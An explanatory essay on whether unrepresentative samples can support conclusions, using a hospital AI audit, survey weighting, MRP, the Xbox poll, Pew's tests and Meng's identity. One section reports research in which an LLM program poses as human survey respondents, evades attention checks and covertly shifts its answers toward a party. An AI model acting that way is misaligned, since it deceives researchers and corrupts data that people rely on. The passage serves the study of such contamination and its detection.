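The traditional way to fill the gap is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose the model may catch or miss each of two patients. It could catch both, only the first, only the second, or neither. If each of these four patterns has a probability of 25%, then learning that the model caught the first patient leaves the chance for the second at 50%, so the first result is no guide to the second.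 One could instead give equal probabilities to the *number* of patients caught, which is zero, one or two. Then a catch in the first case raises the chance for the second to two thirds. According to Williamson, Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction, saw that equal probabilities for complete patterns rule out learning, and so chose other starting points.

Several philosophers doubt that the principle of indifference can justify induction. In *Fool Me Once*, Barnett and Li examine a recent attempt by Roger White and find that induction does no better than random guessing in the attempt's main test cases. Smithson argues that if the principle supports anyone, it supports the sceptic about induction.

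The count of matching subsets cannot justify confidence by itself, but this is no reason to stop learning from samples.

### The presumption applied to groups

The hospital's missing patients pose a problem for the presumption. Group B's true catch rate is 75%, but 200 of its missed cases left no record, so the auditor measures a rate of 83.3% from the other 1,800. More than 99% of the possible sets of 1,800 cases have a catch rate within one point of the true rate. An auditor who knew of no reason to suspect this set could therefore be almost certain of a figure that is more than eight points too high.

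Campbell and Franklin never promised that the presumption would always lead to the truth, and they could call this bad luck. But the auditor may have a reason for suspicion, since in their view a reason "need not be anything very definite", as long as it is more than a bare possibility. They illustrate this with a farming trial that compares two varieties of seed. The experimenter can ignore a difference in the colour of the seed packets, since it almost certainly has no effect on growth. But the experimenter should not plant one variety in the left half of the field and the other in the right, because soil often varies across a field.

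Most audits of people resemble the divided field, because auditors often know that some groups are harder to reach than others. Campbell and Franklin themselves say that someone surveying musical taste should include many types of people, even with no information about music, because other cultural opinions vary between areas and social groups. An auditor who knows nothing about a particular model can reason the same way from the fact that illness and care vary between neighbourhoods. There are also some statistics relevant to Reichenbach's rule, such as the record of the large vaccination surveys, and they are discouraging.

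Campbell and Franklin would lower their confidence only a little when a sample of people or animals comes from one place. That may be reasonable for a claim like "most ravens are black", which would still be true if the estimate were off by eight points, but a finding of a five-point gap between groups would not hold up under an error that large.

Ignorance also makes the presumption easier to keep. An auditor who never asks how the hospital assembled its records will have less reason for suspicion than one who does. Campbell and Franklin can answer that probability is always relative to evidence, so a conclusion can be probable on limited evidence and improbable on fuller evidence. That is true, but the result will affect group B's patients, and they have an interest in what the auditor could easily have found out.

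Even when an auditor has no grounds for suspicion, the counting premise applies only to large subsets, and a large sample may contain very few people from a small group. A sample of 10,000 patients in the network's proportions contains about 20 group B cases. Only about 56% of the possible sets of 20 cases have a catch rate within five points of 75%. If women over 75 make up 5% of group B, the same sample will contain about ten of them and perhaps one who deteriorates. The catch rate for a single case is either 0% or 100%, so it cannot match a true rate of 75%. Peden accepts that the argument fails for samples this small.

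The premise also concerns one property at a time. Suppose that a sample has a 95% chance of matching its population on each of 100 properties, and that these are independent of one another. The chance that it matches on all of them is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. For ten properties it is about 60%. Real properties are rarely independent, since age, for example, goes with the number of medicines a patient takes, and such links can make a complete match more likely. A defender could also ask for a bigger sample. With one about three times as large and the same margins of error, the chance of matching on all 100 would be back to roughly 95%.

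The 0.6% figure is less damaging than it looks, at least for properties of the sample as a whole. It does mean that an auditor cannot infer "this sample is representative", with no property named, from "this sample probably matches on the catch rate". The auditor also cannot search through 100 subgroups for the largest gap and then presume that the sample is accurate about that gap, because extreme results are often the ones where the sample fails to match.

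### Norton's local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it was a mistake to look for one argument that justifies every induction. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) compares inferring that all men are mortal because some are with inferring that all men are Greeks because some are. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is good. According to Norton, this is because biological traits of this kind tend to be common to a whole species, while nationality is not. In his words, "All induction is local": facts about the subject matter justify an induction, and each such fact holds only in a limited domain.

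Sample size can matter little when a property varies little within a population. Chemists can infer the melting point of all bismuth from a single specimen, because bismuth is an element and elements generally have a uniform melting point. The American philosopher Charles Peirce noted in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) that colouring often differs within a species, but the number of main bones in the skeleton does not. A few specimens are therefore a better guide to a species' bone count than to its colouring. A model's catch rate is probably more like colouring, since it can depend on which monitors a clinic uses and how often nurses take readings.

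The hospital auditor could rely on the fact that the sample was drawn at random from a complete list. *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter of Norton's book, includes random sampling among the facts that can justify conclusions about probabilities, and gives DNA identification as an example. Without a random draw, the auditor needs a fact about how patients come to be in the records. Suppose ambulance crews take patients who deteriorate at home to whichever hospital has a free bed, regardless of whether the model flagged them. Then the 200 missing cases would include about 150 that the model caught and 50 that it missed. The records would show 1,350 caught out of 1,800, which is 75%, the true rate.

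In the example as it stands, this fact does not hold, because the missing patients are all ones whom the model failed to flag. Norton's theory explains the auditor's error differently from Williams's. The chapter distinguishes losing a sound bet from making a bet that was never sound. If the climate is stable, someone who expects a snowy winter after many snowy winters and turns out to be wrong has had bad luck, but if the climate is warming, the past winters never justified the prediction. The auditor who reports 83.3% has made an unsound bet, and it would have been unsound even if the number had happened to be correct.

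The two theories may be closer than this suggests. Peden points out that Norton does not explicitly require people to know that their sampling was unbiased, and argues that the match between most large subsets and the population can serve as a local fact when nothing counts against it. But Peden adds that better information should take precedence. Someone who collects 20,000 grains of sand with a filter that favours grains low in silicon should reason from what they know about the filter rather than from the count of subsets. Peden also concedes that Norton's theory does not yet explain what counts against an induction, which an auditor would want it to do.

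Critics have also asked where the justification ends. The auditor's belief about ambulances rests on further inductions, which need local facts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement about whether this regress is harmless, as Norton believes, or leads back to Hume's scepticism, and about whether Norton can do without general rules. The dispute matters less to an auditor than to a philosopher. Without anyone knowing the catch rate, the ambulance service can explain how its crews choose a hospital, and a sample of its dispatch records would show whether crews choose that way.

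## The view that known characteristics can correct an unrepresentative sample

An auditor who knows how a sample differs from the target population can reweight the sample to match. If the hospital's data contain too few older patients, for instance, the auditor can count each older patient more heavily until the sample has the same age mix as the population. Pollsters do this routinely, and some statisticians argue that it can correct even a very unrepresentative sample if enough characteristics are known.

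People who hold this view add that random samples need such corrections too, because not everyone selected responds. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, cite a measure by which the response rate for American polls that dial random telephone numbers fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012.

### Averaging cell by cell

The basic method is called poststratification. The auditor splits the target population into cells, such as "under 75" and "75 and over", uses the sample to estimate the rate in each cell, and then averages those rates according to the cells' sizes in the population:

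$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j \, \hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of people in cell $j$ of the target population, and $\hat{y}_j$ is the estimated rate in that cell.

Suppose half of group B's 2,000 deteriorating patients are under 75, with a catch rate of 85%, and the other half are older, with a catch rate of 65%. Group B's overall rate is then 75%, as before. The auditor obtains data on 500 of these patients, but 80% of them are under 75.

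| Group B cases | Share of all cases | Cases in sample | Caught in sample | Catch rate in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 50% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 75 and over | 50% | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The model caught 405 of the 500, or 81%, so it appears to work slightly better for group B than for group A (80%). Weighting gives each age band its true share of one half. Group B's estimated rate is then 75%, the average of 85% for younger patients and 65% for older ones, and the five-point gap reappears. The weighted estimate is somewhat less precise because 100 older patients now represent half the group. Its margin of error is about five points either way, compared with less than four for 500 cases with the right age mix.

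In this example, $N_j$ is the number of patients in age band $j$ who deteriorated, since the catch rate is a share of those patients. A hospital register lists the ages of all patients, but the auditor may have to estimate how many in each band deteriorated, and any error in those estimates carries over to the result.

Weighting worked here under the assumption that, within each cell, the people in the data have the same average rate as everyone in that cell. This is weaker than assuming that the whole sample is random. Older patients can be a quarter as likely as younger ones to enter the data, as long as the model catches those who do enter at the same rate as other older patients. Each cell, like each of Neyman's strata, must also have some people in the data.

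Now suppose that the older patients in the data have a catch rate of 75% instead of 65%, perhaps because the hospital keeps better records on people whom staff reached in time. The weighted estimate is the average of 85% and 75%, which is 80%, and the gap with group A vanishes. If $W_j$ is a cell's share of the population, the remaining bias is

$$\text{bias} = \sum_j W_j \times (\text{rate in the data in cell } j - \text{true rate in cell } j)$$

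which here is 0.5 × 10, or five points. Weighting still helped, because the unweighted figure would have been 83%.

Weighting doesn't always help. If the older patients in the data had a catch rate of 45%, the unweighted estimate would be 77%, only two points too high. Weighting would lower it to 65%, ten points too low, because it would give more influence to the few older patients in the data, who aren't typical of older patients in the target population.

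Weighting can also leave the bias unchanged. The 200 missed cases in group B left no record in the network. If 100 of those patients were under 75 and 100 were older, the remaining 1,800 would have exactly the right age mix. The auditor would find no age imbalance to correct, and the estimate would stay at 83.3%.

### Borrowing from similar cells

Defenders of weighting can respond to these failures by using more characteristics. If older patients in the data differ from other older patients because more of them live near a large clinic, the auditor can make separate cells for each clinic. But two age bands, two sexes and 25 clinics make 100 cells. A sample of 500 cases then averages five per cell, and some cells will probably be empty.

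Multilevel regression with poststratification, usually shortened to MRP, is a way to use many small cells. The auditor first fits a statistical model to the whole sample, such as

$$\Pr(\text{caught}) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\alpha + a_{\text{age}} + a_{\text{sex}} + a_{\text{clinic}})$$

The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. The baseline is $\alpha$, and each $a$ raises or lowers it for people of a certain age, sex or clinic. The model is "multilevel" because it also assumes that the effects within a group, such as the 25 clinic effects, come from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the auditor estimates from the data. This assumption pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, strongly if the clinic has few patients and only slightly if it has many. The auditor then uses the fitted model to predict a rate for every cell, including empty ones, and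 averages the predictions with the poststratification formula.

A simplified calculation shows the effect of the pull. Suppose the sample has four women over 75 from one clinic, and the hospital's model caught one of them, or 25%. Among similar patients elsewhere, it caught 65%. If the auditor counts the similar patients as 16 extra cases, the estimate for the cell is (1 + 16 × 0.65) / 20, or 57%. If the cell had contained 100 women and the model had caught 25, the same calculation would give about 31%.

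This is sensible when the aim is a good overall average, but in an audit it can hide a real failure. The model may be failing older women at that clinic, and with only four cases the auditor would still report 57%. It can also shrink the gap between groups. Suppose the sample has 20 group B cases and the model caught 15 of them, or 75%. If the auditor pulls that rate towards group A's 80%, giving the 80% the weight of 16 cases, the estimate becomes 77% and a five-point gap shrinks to about three. The auditor can exempt group B's own effect from this adjustment, but the estimate of that effect then rests on only 20 people again.

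### The Xbox election forecast

The best-known success of MRP came from a very unrepresentative sample. Wang and colleagues ran a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The unadjusted responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

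Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. These answers combine into 176,256 possible cells, about one for every two respondents. Wang and colleagues used a multilevel model to estimate support for Barack Obama in each cell and took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. They used no later population data, so that a forecaster could have done the same during the campaign.

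On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. They also checked their estimates for groups that seem unlikely to appear in a survey of gamers. For women aged 65 and over, they estimated Obama's support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

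These numbers are impressive, although the figures for groups come from comparisons with another survey, since ballots don't record who cast them. For an auditor, errors in the *differences* between groups matter more, and these varied more. Among the 30 largest groups defined by two characteristics, the estimate was about seven points too high for white moderates and one point too low for white conservatives, so the gap between them was off by about eight points. The estimates for white women and white men were both about three points too high, so the gap between them was almost exactly right.

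The choice of characteristics probably explains much of the success. A person's party and last vote predict their next vote very well, so within a cell such as young male Democrats who voted for Obama in 2008, it matters little who answered. In another analysis of the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted first for demographics and then for party as well. The second adjustment showed that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from changes in the proportions of Democrats and Republicans answering. Gelman, who worked on both analyses, found strong evidence of the same bias in polls from the 2012 and 2016 elections, with supporters becoming more willing to respond when their candidate was doing well.

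An auditor who weights by age and sex is like a pollster who doesn't know anyone's party. The auditor would want a characteristic that predicts whether the model misses a patient about as well as party predicts a vote, and would need to know how common that characteristic is in the target population. Such characteristics may exist, but hospitals don't collect data on them for this purpose.

The size of the Xbox sample also helped, since even the 7% who were women numbered about 24,000. Cerina and Duch observe in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that recent successes with MRP on unrepresentative samples have relied on good data, large samples, or both.

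### Weighted samples of paid volunteers

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested weighting on a much wider range of questions. In the summer of 2021 it gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three came from panels recruited by sending invitations to randomly chosen addresses. The other three were opt-in samples of people who had signed up through advertisements, reward websites and similar routes. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the randomly recruited panels and 5.8 points for the opt-in samples.

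The errors fell very unevenly across groups. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) gives average errors over the 25 benchmarks that were available for separate groups (where the table shows a range, the group's figure lies somewhere within it):

| US adults | Average error, randomly recruited panels (points) | Average error, opt-in samples (points) |
|---|---|---|
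| Aged 18 to 29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Hispanic | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black, not Hispanic | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| White, not Hispanic | 1.7 to 2.6 | 5.8 |

Errors in the opt-in samples varied little by education, ranging from 6.0 to 6.8 points. But anyone using those samples to compare young with old adults, or Hispanic with white adults, would have been comparing a poor estimate with a better one. For example, the samples overstated the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points overall and by 25 points among Hispanic adults. These errors alone would shift the measured difference between Hispanic adults and all adults by nine points.

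Pew's explanation is that many respondents who said they were young or Hispanic probably were not. About 0.1% of US adults receive three or more of the four government benefits in the survey. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of all respondents claimed to, as did 15% to 18% of those who said they were under 30. Among self-described Hispanic respondents, 19% in the opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with about 2% on the other panels. Pew calls such people bogus respondents, who want the reward for finishing a survey and may say whatever seems likely to qualify them for it. Some of the false ages may also come from the form's design, since respondents picked their year of birth from a menu with the most recent years at the top.

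Here some people in a cell don't belong in it, whereas the older patients in the hospital example were correctly classified but untypical. Suppose an auditor pays former patients to report online whether staff acted before their condition worsened, and 100 people say they belong to group B. Of these, 80 are genuine, and 60 of them answer "yes", which matches the true rate of 75%. The other 20 are impostors who answer "yes" to everything. The measured rate is therefore 80%, and the gap with group A disappears again. Weighting group B up to its share of the population would only increase the impostors' weight along with everyone else's. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) makes the same point about more elaborate corrections for opt-in samples, which statisticians developed on the assumption that the answers are accurate.

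One such error made news in December 2023, when an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the result almost certainly wrong, and UnHerd reports that Pew put the figure for that age group at about 3%.

The obvious remedy is to remove the bogus respondents before weighting. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tried three ways of doing this on an opt-in survey of 11,114 people from November 2024. Trap questions, which asked about things almost nobody has done, worked fairly well. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. Dropping everyone who fell for at least one trap removed 18% of the sample. Before this removal, changing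 the order of the answers shifted results by an average of 7 points for all adults and 12 points for Hispanic adults, a sign that people were picking whatever came first. Afterwards, the shifts were 3 and 5 points. An automated screening service did almost as well but rejected nearly half the sample. Matching people to voter registration records made matters worse, mainly because it removed genuine respondents who preferred not to give their names.

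Screening also exposed a bias in the sample. Before the automated screening, the weighted sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris level at 48% each, close to the actual result. Afterwards, Harris led by six points. Mercer infers that the genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, even after weighting by age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, and that bogus respondents had cancelled this out because they tend to claim they voted for the winner. An auditor who saw only the unscreened result would have had good reason to trust the sample.

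Pew's findings do not refute the Xbox study. Pew treats recent election polls as an exception to the rule that random recruitment gives more accurate results. Its randomly recruited panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, even though the weights accounted for voter registration and volunteering. The opt-in samples were within three points. Weighting can work well when people answer honestly and the characteristics are closely tied to the question. But an auditor has no benchmark for the catch rate, so cannot tell whether the weighting has worked.

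### Answers from AI programs

Most of the bogus respondents in Pew's tests could be identified by their careless answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that AI programs can avoid such carelessness. Westwood built a program around a language model, software that generates text, and had it complete surveys while posing as people of various ages, incomes and ethnic groups. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive respondents. It also never claimed to have done something impossible, the kind of false answer that Mercer's trap questions are designed to catch.

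Westwood then instructed the program to favour one political party. Its answers about candidates changed almost completely, but its reported party affiliation did not. This defeats even the adjustment that worked well for the Xbox data, because the false answers come with believable characteristics. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each.

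Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this shows contamination is possible, not that it has happened. They argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the program's code, so others can't check the results. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another has advised it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

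The available measurements mostly support this view for now. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 study of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text probably not written by a person. At a thirteenth company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses, so the risk of AI-written responses seems to depend heavily on where an auditor buys the sample. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch reports that, in a separate check, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Four of the five AI systems in that check were ordinary commercial products, and a program built to avoid detection may be harder to catch.

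None of this work measures whether AI-written answers are concentrated in particular groups. Westwood assigned the program's identities in proportion to the census, but someone running such a program for money would have the same reason as other bogus respondents to claim to belong to hard-to-reach groups. Small groups are also easier to distort. In a survey of 1,500 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 30 members. Adding ten false respondents to those 30 would make a quarter of the group's answers false.

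Some researchers openly use language models to simulate survey answers, asking them to respond as members of a given group would. An auditor might use this method to fill in answers for groups with no respondents. Pew tested the idea in 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated answers were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

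Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading LLMs with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models were less accurate for ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Their answers for particular groups were further from the truth than the survey's average answer. Using that average for every group would hide every disparity, and is the extreme case of the pull towards the average in MRP. The models did produce differences between groups, but they exaggerated them on some topics, understated them on others, and rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

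## The view that representativeness cannot be shown from the data

An auditor who weights a sample by age assumes that the older patients in the sample are like the older patients missing from it. Sceptics object that nobody can check this from the sample alone. An auditor can compare the sample with the population only on characteristics already measured for both, such as age, sex and clinic, and the catch rate is not one of these.

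In the hospital example, group B's true catch rate could be anything from 75% to 85%, depending on how many of the 200 cases with no record the model caught. The other 1,800 records, including the ages and sexes in them, are the same whatever that number is, so the auditor cannot determine the true rate by analyzing them.

Engineers face this problem when they have to show that a machine-learning component is safe. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), specialists from companies such as Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF write that a sample cannot be shown to be representative if the population's distribution is unknown. They list proving representativeness among the open problems for their industries. They also note that, with images, an engineer can detect some unrepresentative samples but cannot guarantee that a sample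 is representative. The same is true of patients. A data scientist can detect that a sample has too few older people, but having the right number doesn't show that the sample is representative in other respects.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to study human rights violations, reverses the presumption that Campbell and Franklin defend. HRDAG's *Yes, Your Dataset is Probably Biased*, published in February 2026, advises readers to expect bias in any dataset that is neither a census nor a carefully designed random sample. It cites a project that counted deaths in Iraq, where incidents that killed several people were more likely to be recorded than other incidents. It also cites sexual violence, which is far more likely to be recorded if a third party witnessed it. In both cases the chance of being recorded depends on the event itself, and no one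 can tell from the recorded events how many others are missing.

Taken literally, the engineers' statement also applies to random samples, since nobody can show that a particular random draw matched its population. Neyman answered that this is unnecessary, because the statistician knows how often such draws go wrong. HRDAG accepts this and exempts careful random samples. So the sceptic's argument is strongest when something other than random selection determined who is in the data. This is the case for most data about people, given how low response rates have been in recent government surveys.

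### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived the three-factor formula used in the vaccination study, which Meng later co-wrote. The derivation takes a few lines and makes no assumption about how people got into the data.

Let $I_i$ be 1 if the data include person $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $y_i$ be that person's value, such as 1 for a caught case and 0 for a missed one, and let $f = n/N$ be the share of the population in the data. A bar means an average over the whole population. The sample average is then $\overline{Iy}/f$, and subtracting the population average gives

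$$\text{error} = \frac{\overline{Iy}}{f} - \bar{y} = \frac{\overline{Iy} - f\,\bar{y}}{f} = \frac{\text{cov}(I, y)}{f}$$

Here cov stands for covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals their correlation, $r$, multiplied by both of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of $y$ is $s$. That of $I$, which is always 0 or 1, is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Putting these in gives

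$$\text{error} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times s$$

The middle term is the square root of the ratio of missing people to people in the data. Group B has 200 cases missing and 1,800 present, so this term is one third. The standard deviation is 0.43 and the error is 8.3 percentage points, so the correlation is 0.58.

In a large population, a far weaker correlation can do as much damage. Suppose a survey collects 250,000 answers in a country of 250 million adults, half of whom would answer "yes", so that $s$ is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is

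$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{249{,}750{,}000}{250{,}000}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.079$$

The survey's estimate is 57.9%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points, but the true figure is 50%. A simple random sample of 40 people would typically be off by the same 7.9 points.

A correlation as small as 0.005 can still matter. It is small mainly because hardly anyone is in the data. In this example, it means that about 116 of every 100,000 people who would say "yes" take part, compared with 84 of every 100,000 who would say "no", a difference that would surprise few survey researchers.

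Pollsters can usually ignore population size because random selection keeps the correlation near $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the correlation shrinks as the population grows and cancels the effect of the larger population on the error. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing makes the correlation shrink. In a town of 250,000 adults, a survey of 250 people with a correlation of 0.005 would also be off by 7.9 points, but that is only 2.5 times the typical error of a random sample of 250. In the national survey, the same error is 79 times the typical error of a random sample of 250,000.

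Covering a large share of the population helps less than one might expect. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of a population are worth no more than a random sample of 400. By the same formula, the hospital's records of 1,800 out of 2,000 cases are worth about 27 cases chosen at random.

The auditor would need to know $r$ to correct the error, and Meng explains why it cannot be estimated from the sample. Everyone in the sample has $I = 1$, so $I$ does not vary and cannot be correlated with anything. Such an estimate is logically impossible, because anyone who had it could use the identity to calculate the error and subtract it.

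Meng thinks we can still learn about $r$ from similar datasets whose errors later came to light. Chooi (2026) tried this in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, using a survey of 60,000 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters had chosen respondents to match the population on characteristics such as gender and race, but Donald Trump's supporters were still underrepresented. After an adjustment for turnout, the correlation was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in Meng's analysis of the 2016 election. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people were no more accurate than random samples of 12 to 22. When Chooi corrected the 2024 figures with the average correlation from 2016, the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5.

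Chooi attributes this success to the similarity between the two elections and warns that it may not last. A hospital auditor could use the same method if somebody had once traced every case for a full year. The auditor would have to assume that patients still go missing from the data for the same reasons.

### Three surveys and an official count

The sceptic's argument says that a sample *could* be badly wrong without anyone being able to tell. The vaccination surveys show that this happens to competent people with large budgets. Bradley and colleagues compare the three surveys' designs and errors:

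| | Facebook survey | Census Bureau survey | Small panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of respondents | Active Facebook users | The 81% or so of households with a phone number or email address on file | Postal addresses |
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a round | 1,000 a round |
| Weighting included education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error in May 2021 (points) | 17 | 14 | 4.2 |

All three surveys used random selection at some stage. The Facebook survey drew a random sample of users each day, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from its list. But many people were not on those lists, and many of those invited did not answer. The panel's organisers recruited from a list of nearly all addresses, and about half of the members they invited to a round took part.

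The two large surveys were only a few points too high in January 2021, and their errors grew as more people got vaccinated. An auditor who found them acceptable in January would have been badly misled by May.

Bradley and colleagues could explain only part of the overestimate. After weighting, the Facebook sample still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and it had about half as many Black and Asian respondents as it should have. Vaccination was less common among people without degrees and among Black adults, so their underrepresentation explains some of the overestimate. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by both education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Political party may also have mattered, but neither large survey asked about it. US census agencies are not allowed to ask, and there is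 no undisputed population figure for party to weight towards.

They also weighted one March round of the small panel only by age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The panel's estimate went from one point too high to two points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at the time. So the panel's advantage came mostly from how its organisers recruited people.

The official count was also imperfect, since late reports could change it by about 5%. If it was off by that much, the Facebook survey's error in May was between 14 and 20 points.

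Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reported similar results from India, comparing a Facebook survey with a typical sample of 25,000 and a designed survey with a typical sample of 2,700. Both overestimated vaccination, but the larger one was further off.

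A survey that gets the national figure wrong can also be wrong about which places have the lowest uptake. Bradley and colleagues tested the surveys' rankings of states with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a survey puts every pair of states in the right order and 0 if it does no better than guessing. In March 2021 the correlation was 0.31 for the Facebook survey and 0.26 for the Census Bureau's, so each ordered about two thirds of the pairs correctly. In May the correlations were 0.78 and 0.74, so each ordered nearly nine in ten pairs correctly.

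### The reply from the survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, responded to an early version of the study. They helped design and run the Facebook survey, and they agreed that it overestimated vaccination. But they had built it to spot local outbreaks within days, which takes many answers from each county, rather than to produce a national percentage. For much of the pandemic, the survey's reports of local illness closely tracked official case counts.

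They also thought the poor ranking in March was due more to the difficulty of the task than to the survey. At that time, vaccination rates ranged only from about 20% to 40% across states, and many states were nearly tied. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the Facebook survey did on 27 March. By the summer, matching the survey required 15,000 to 20,000 people.

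This reply is strong because the same data were as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 respondents for estimating the national percentage, but as informative as one of several thousand for ranking states. No single number, then, describes how good a dataset is. Meng had already written in 2018 that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Showing that a sample gets one figure wrong does not show that it gets every comparison wrong, though whether biases cancel in a comparison is a separate question.

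Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that Meng's correlation can rise while people's willingness to answer stays the same. In their example, half the population is four times as likely to respond as the other half and twice as likely to be vaccinated, so the vaccination rate among respondents is 1.2 times the true rate. The survey's error therefore grows from 3 points when the true rate is 15% to 12 points when it is 60%. Bradley and colleagues make the same point in the published version of their paper. Their data therefore do not show that the large surveys were getting worse at reaching people.

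The example also weakens the recommendation by the survey's defenders to use it to follow changes over time. The true rate rises by 45 points, but the survey shows a rise of 54. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did overestimate how fast vaccination was rising. The Facebook survey could reliably show that uptake was going up, but not by how much.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's last objection concerns measurement error. Meng's identity holds only if the recorded answers are true, as Meng says. They imagine a perfect random sample in a half-vaccinated population, with an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to have had the vaccine. The estimate is 50 percentage points too high, and putting that error into the identity gives a large "correlation" between vaccination and being recorded, even though selection was flawless. In a second example, only vaccinated people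 respond, but the question is so confusing that half of them answer it wrongly. The survey correctly reports 50%, so the identity gives a correlation of zero.

This may matter for the vaccination study because the surveys used different questions. The two large ones asked directly whether respondents had received a vaccine. The small panel asked whether respondents knew anyone who had, and "Yes, I have received the vaccine" was one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that people who felt awkward about being unvaccinated could answer the panel's question more honestly, because they could say that a relative had received it. Nobody had tested the two wordings on the same people. Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure then covers errors of every kind and is no longer strictly a correlation.

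So the 17-point error stands, but its cause is less certain than the formula suggests. That uncertainty gives an auditor little reason to trust such data. The second example strengthens the sceptic's case, because it shows that a survey can match its benchmark exactly even when its respondents are badly unrepresentative and their answers badly inaccurate.

### Checks on who responded

Survey statisticians have tools for detecting an unbalanced response. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed one called the R-indicator:

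$$R = 1 - 2S$$

$S$ is the standard deviation of people's chances of responding. It cannot exceed 0.5, so $R$ lies between 0 and 1. An $R$ of 1 means that everyone was equally likely to respond.

Each person either responds or does not, so nobody can observe an individual's chance of responding. Statisticians instead estimate average chances for groups defined by known characteristics, such as age or region. Schouten and colleagues therefore distinguish two senses of a representative response, and this distinction is a technical form of the sceptic's argument. In the strong sense, everyone has the same chance of responding, which they say nobody can ever test. In the weak sense, the average chance is the same in every category of some known characteristic, which can be tested.

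The hospital's telephone audit reached 80% of group B's caught patients but only 40% of the missed ones. With the same two age bands as before (catch rates of 85% and 65%), 74% of the younger patients and 66% of the older ones answered. The R-indicator for age is 0.92, which looks excellent, but it would be 0.65 if the auditor could see each patient's real chance of answering. Weighting by age would lower the measured catch rate only from 85.7% to 85.3%, which is still more than ten points too high.

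$R$ can also be high simply because few people responded. At a response rate of 1%, people's chances of responding cannot vary much, so $R$ cannot fall below 0.8 however selective the response was. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) adds that $R$ measures how even the response was, not how closely the final sample matches the population, and that chances of responding are undefined for non-random samples.

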